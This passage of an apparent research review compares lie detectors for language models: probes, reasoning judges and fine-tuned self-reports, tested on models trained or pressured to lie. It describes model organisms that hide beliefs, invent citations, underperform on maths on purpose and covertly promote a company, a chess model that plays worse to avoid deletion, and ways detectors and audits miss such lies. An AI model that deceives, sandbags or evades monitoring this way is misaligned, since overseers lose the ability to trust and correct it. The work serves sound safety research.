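All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability. This is encouraging for probes, though some role-play prompts may have changed what the model believed.

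### Lies that come from training

The results were much worse for models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues made 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One type assumes that the user is a woman, another invents academic citations in answers about AI safety, and another underperforms on maths questions asked in English. Each discusses its secret openly in its reasoning but denies it in its answer.

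To make them, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's responses, had GPT-5.5 correct them lightly, and fine-tuned the model on the corrected responses without the prompt. They kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. This reasoning was also trained, so it might not reflect what the model computed. The researchers therefore gave some of the models new tasks that depend on the belief indirectly. For example, a French translation of "I went to the bakery" has a different verb ending if the speaker is a woman. Of the models trained to assume a gender, the older Qwen model acted on that assumption in 60% of such tasks and the newer one in 78%. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

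The table gives median scores. For the judge, it shows only the result on trained lies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Judge reading the reasoning | – | 0.82 | – | – |

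The judge had an advantage because the researchers had selected the lies by looking for the hidden belief in the same reasoning. Its score doesn't show that it would catch a model that kept the belief out of its reasoning. The two probes still ranked lies above honest answers with an AUROC of 0.75, so much of their failure came from the cut-off, which Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary chat responses. Choosing a better cut-off would require labelled lies from the model under investigation.

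Prompting a model to hide the user's gender, instead of training it to, helps show whether training or the type of lie caused the poor results. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did poorly on the prompted model, but Did-You-Lie reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline on the trained model.

They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other kinds of evidence. That fits the numbers, but in October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI reported much better results with probes on organisms from the same study. They trained larger probes, which combine six layers and many tokens, on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources. The labels recorded whether the model's last reply contradicted something already established, usually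 in the conversation itself. In many transcripts, the model gives a wrong answer and then says "Yes" when asked whether it answered accurately.

On Qwen 3.6 27B, these probes were used to distinguish false denials of a hidden goal from true denials of goals that the model didn't have. The AUROC was above 0.90 for four of the seven organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that assume a gender, and 0.63 for the one that underperforms in maths. These scores aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones, partly because Hollinsworth and colleagues dropped honest denials that a judge of the reasoning found suspicious. The probes also had little advantage over the model's output. When asked whether it had responded truthfully, the model gave a higher probability to an admission of lying after false denials than after true ones, and this measure had a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as the probes.

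Cooney and colleagues treat the maths organism's denials as lies because it so often reasons about underperforming. But the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour, so Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism may not believe it has the goal of underperforming when it is merely asked about it. The experiments don't settle whether the probe missed lies or the labels were wrong.

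Another of their models promotes a fictional cloud company, but only to enterprise customers, and denies doing so. The probe detected the model's denials to enterprise customers almost perfectly, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to users on the free plan. An auditor who tested the model as an ordinary user would therefore have found almost nothing.

### Lies that nobody ordered

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project involving Anthropic and its research fellows, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) mostly studied lies that models chose to tell under pressure. They created 12 settings. In one, a chess-playing model learns that its developers will delete it if its rating exceeds 1,200, and then picks a worse move than the best it can find. In another, a model copies an answer marked with a star but explains its choice without mentioning the star. Some role-play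 and debate settings came closer to ordering the model to lie.

Hopkins and colleagues first asked for the model's answer in a neutral context, then applied pressure and looked for a contradiction. GPT-5 reviewed the resulting labels with access to the correct answers and changed about a quarter of them. Many apparent cases of sycophancy, for example, were probably random changes of answer. They say they find even their best labels hard to trust.

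They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, which changes the model instead of adding a probe. On the types of lie used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. Training on one claimed inability carried over to another, but training on factual lies didn't carry over to role-play. Ying and colleagues similarly found truth directions that worked on only one dataset.

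They offer three explanations. The model may have no access to the cause of its answer, so it can't know that the star influenced it. Some of the answers labelled as lies may be reflexes. And a role may change the model's beliefs, in which case the detector learns to recognise a change of context. The last two explanations attribute the result at least partly to faulty labels, so it is weaker evidence against lie detection than the AUROC suggests.

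Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with false answers that Chinese models give to politically sensitive questions. They did not have to instruct or train these models to lie. Another language model labelled the answers, and the researchers kept only those it rated clearly false or clearly truthful. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. Leaving out the doubtful answers makes this test easier than monitoring everything a model writes.

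### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A probe can also fail because its training data never separated truth from what the model was supposed to say. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In the game in which Gemma 2 9B learned to tell an ally the secret bit and a rival the opposite, the possible cases are:

| Listener | Secret bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
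| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

If the training set contains only the ally's trials, the labels for "true bit" and "expected answer" are identical, so training on either set of labels produces the same probe. On the rival's trials the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the true bit and the expected answer must add up to 1. The AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit was therefore also an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer, and it was not evidence that the model had stopped representing the truth.

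The probe trained on both kinds of trial, which scored 1.000, had about twice as many examples, so its advantage may not come only from separating the two labels. Jayabahu also tested whether the probe simply reads a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a variant where the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues, a probe trained on both listeners was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. However, that model had been instructed to deceive, and rewards never produced reliable deception in this variant.

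A probe can do well on honest answers and still have this problem. For one prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, a newly fitted probe and one fitted on a different prompt were both perfect on the ally's trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the other scored 0.986. The probes trained on Alice's questions to the quirky models had the same ambiguity.

Labels based on instructions create a similar problem. If a model lies in 5% of cases when told to be honest and in 80% when told to deceive, and both instructions are equally common, the instruction matches what the model does in ½ × (95% + 80%) = 87.5% of cases. A probe can therefore score well by detecting only the instruction.

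*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, from September 2026, tests how much this matters in role-play. It uses 8,916 answers from three models. The models gave half the answers as an ordinary assistant and half in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the role. These labels mark role-played falsehoods, so a probe that follows the character's beliefs would fail the test but might still be reading the model correctly.

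In the first test, each answer came after the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the role. In the second, both the true and the false answer came after the role-play prompt. In the third, only the false answer obeyed the prompt. The prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" above "[11]". The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes.

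| What the probe was trained to separate | Original prompts | Same role-play prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Instructed lies and honest answers (Did-You-Lie) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements, including negations | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
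| The same, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The probes whose training labels depended least on the prompt held up best in role-play, but all of the first four ranked false answers that followed the prompt above true answers that didn't. The new probe in the last row was also trained on questions that separate the truth from the expected answer, much as the rival's trials do in Jayabahu's game. Those questions target exactly this weakness, which partly explains the probe's perfect score in the last column. Its 0.98 on role-play is better evidence, because its training data contained no role-play characters. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, Did-You-Lie scored almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the role-play prompt.

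### Misleading with true statements

A model can also deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of Samuel Bronston, who was asked in court whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one in Zurich for six months, which was true but falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account.

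Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one, and one that is true but misleading. For the question of what a hippopotamus eats, these were that it is a herbivore, that it is a carnivore, and that most African predators hunt antelope and zebras. When told to mislead without lying and shown two examples, Gemma 2 9B gave the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B gave it 67 times, while Mistral 7B mostly gave the honest answer.

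Berger then trained truth probes on Azaria and Mitchell's statements. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer that the Llama and Gemma probes classified as false, first for probes trained and tested on separate sentences, then for probes trained and tested on sentences that answer a question.

| Probe | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, separate sentences | 84 | 54 | 23 |
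| Llama, after a question | 84 | 74 | 7 |
| Gemma, separate sentences | 84 | 47 | 18 |
| Gemma, after a question | 80 | 64 | 5 |

The probes for separate sentences passed about half of the misleading truths. In a sense this is correct, because the statements are true, and a better truth probe would pass more of them. Including the question made the misleading answers easier to catch, perhaps because a remark about predators doesn't answer a question about a hippopotamus. A misleading truth that did answer the question might still pass.

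Berger suggests combining a truth probe with a probe for what the model expects its listener to believe. Together, they could flag a true statement that the model expects to give the listener a false belief, but Berger did not build such a detector.

### How much data and access a lie probe needs

Goyal and colleagues estimated in November 2026 what an outside auditor would need to detect instructed lies. Using Liars' Bench transcripts of four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, they varied the number of labelled transcripts from 100 to 3,000, the size of the probe, and its inputs. The inputs were the text alone, the text with its probabilities, or both of these plus hidden states, starting with the layer nearest the output.

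One layer of hidden states and 100 labelled transcripts gave an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without hidden states. One layer and 3,000 transcripts gave 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035 when there were 3,000 transcripts. An auditor who can get one layer from a developer therefore gains little by asking for the rest, at least for this kind of lie. The exception was Mistral, whose scores kept improving with more layers.

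A hundred labels take little work to produce here, since the statements are simple facts and the researchers know which instruction the model received. When a model lies without being told to, each label also requires evidence of what the model believes, and the review by Hopkins and colleagues shows how often a first attempt to establish this is wrong.

The small numbers also apply only to the kind of lie used in training. With all the data and layers, the average AUROC was 0.99 on instructed lies but 0.67 on other kinds. It fell to about 0.5 for Llama and Mistral on answers that the model had changed because of a user's harmful intentions. For probes that could read hidden states, adding transcripts of instructed lies beyond about 560 tended to make these scores slightly worse.

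More varied data may help, though the evidence is mixed. Hopkins and colleagues found that training on several types of lie together did not improve results on new types. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on transcripts from 28 sources and found that they were still improving when the training set reached about 153,000 examples. The test was on AI agents that secretly worked on a task the user hadn't requested. An auditor who already has 500 transcripts of instructed lies should probably use the next 500 labels on other kinds, at least to find out where the probe fails.
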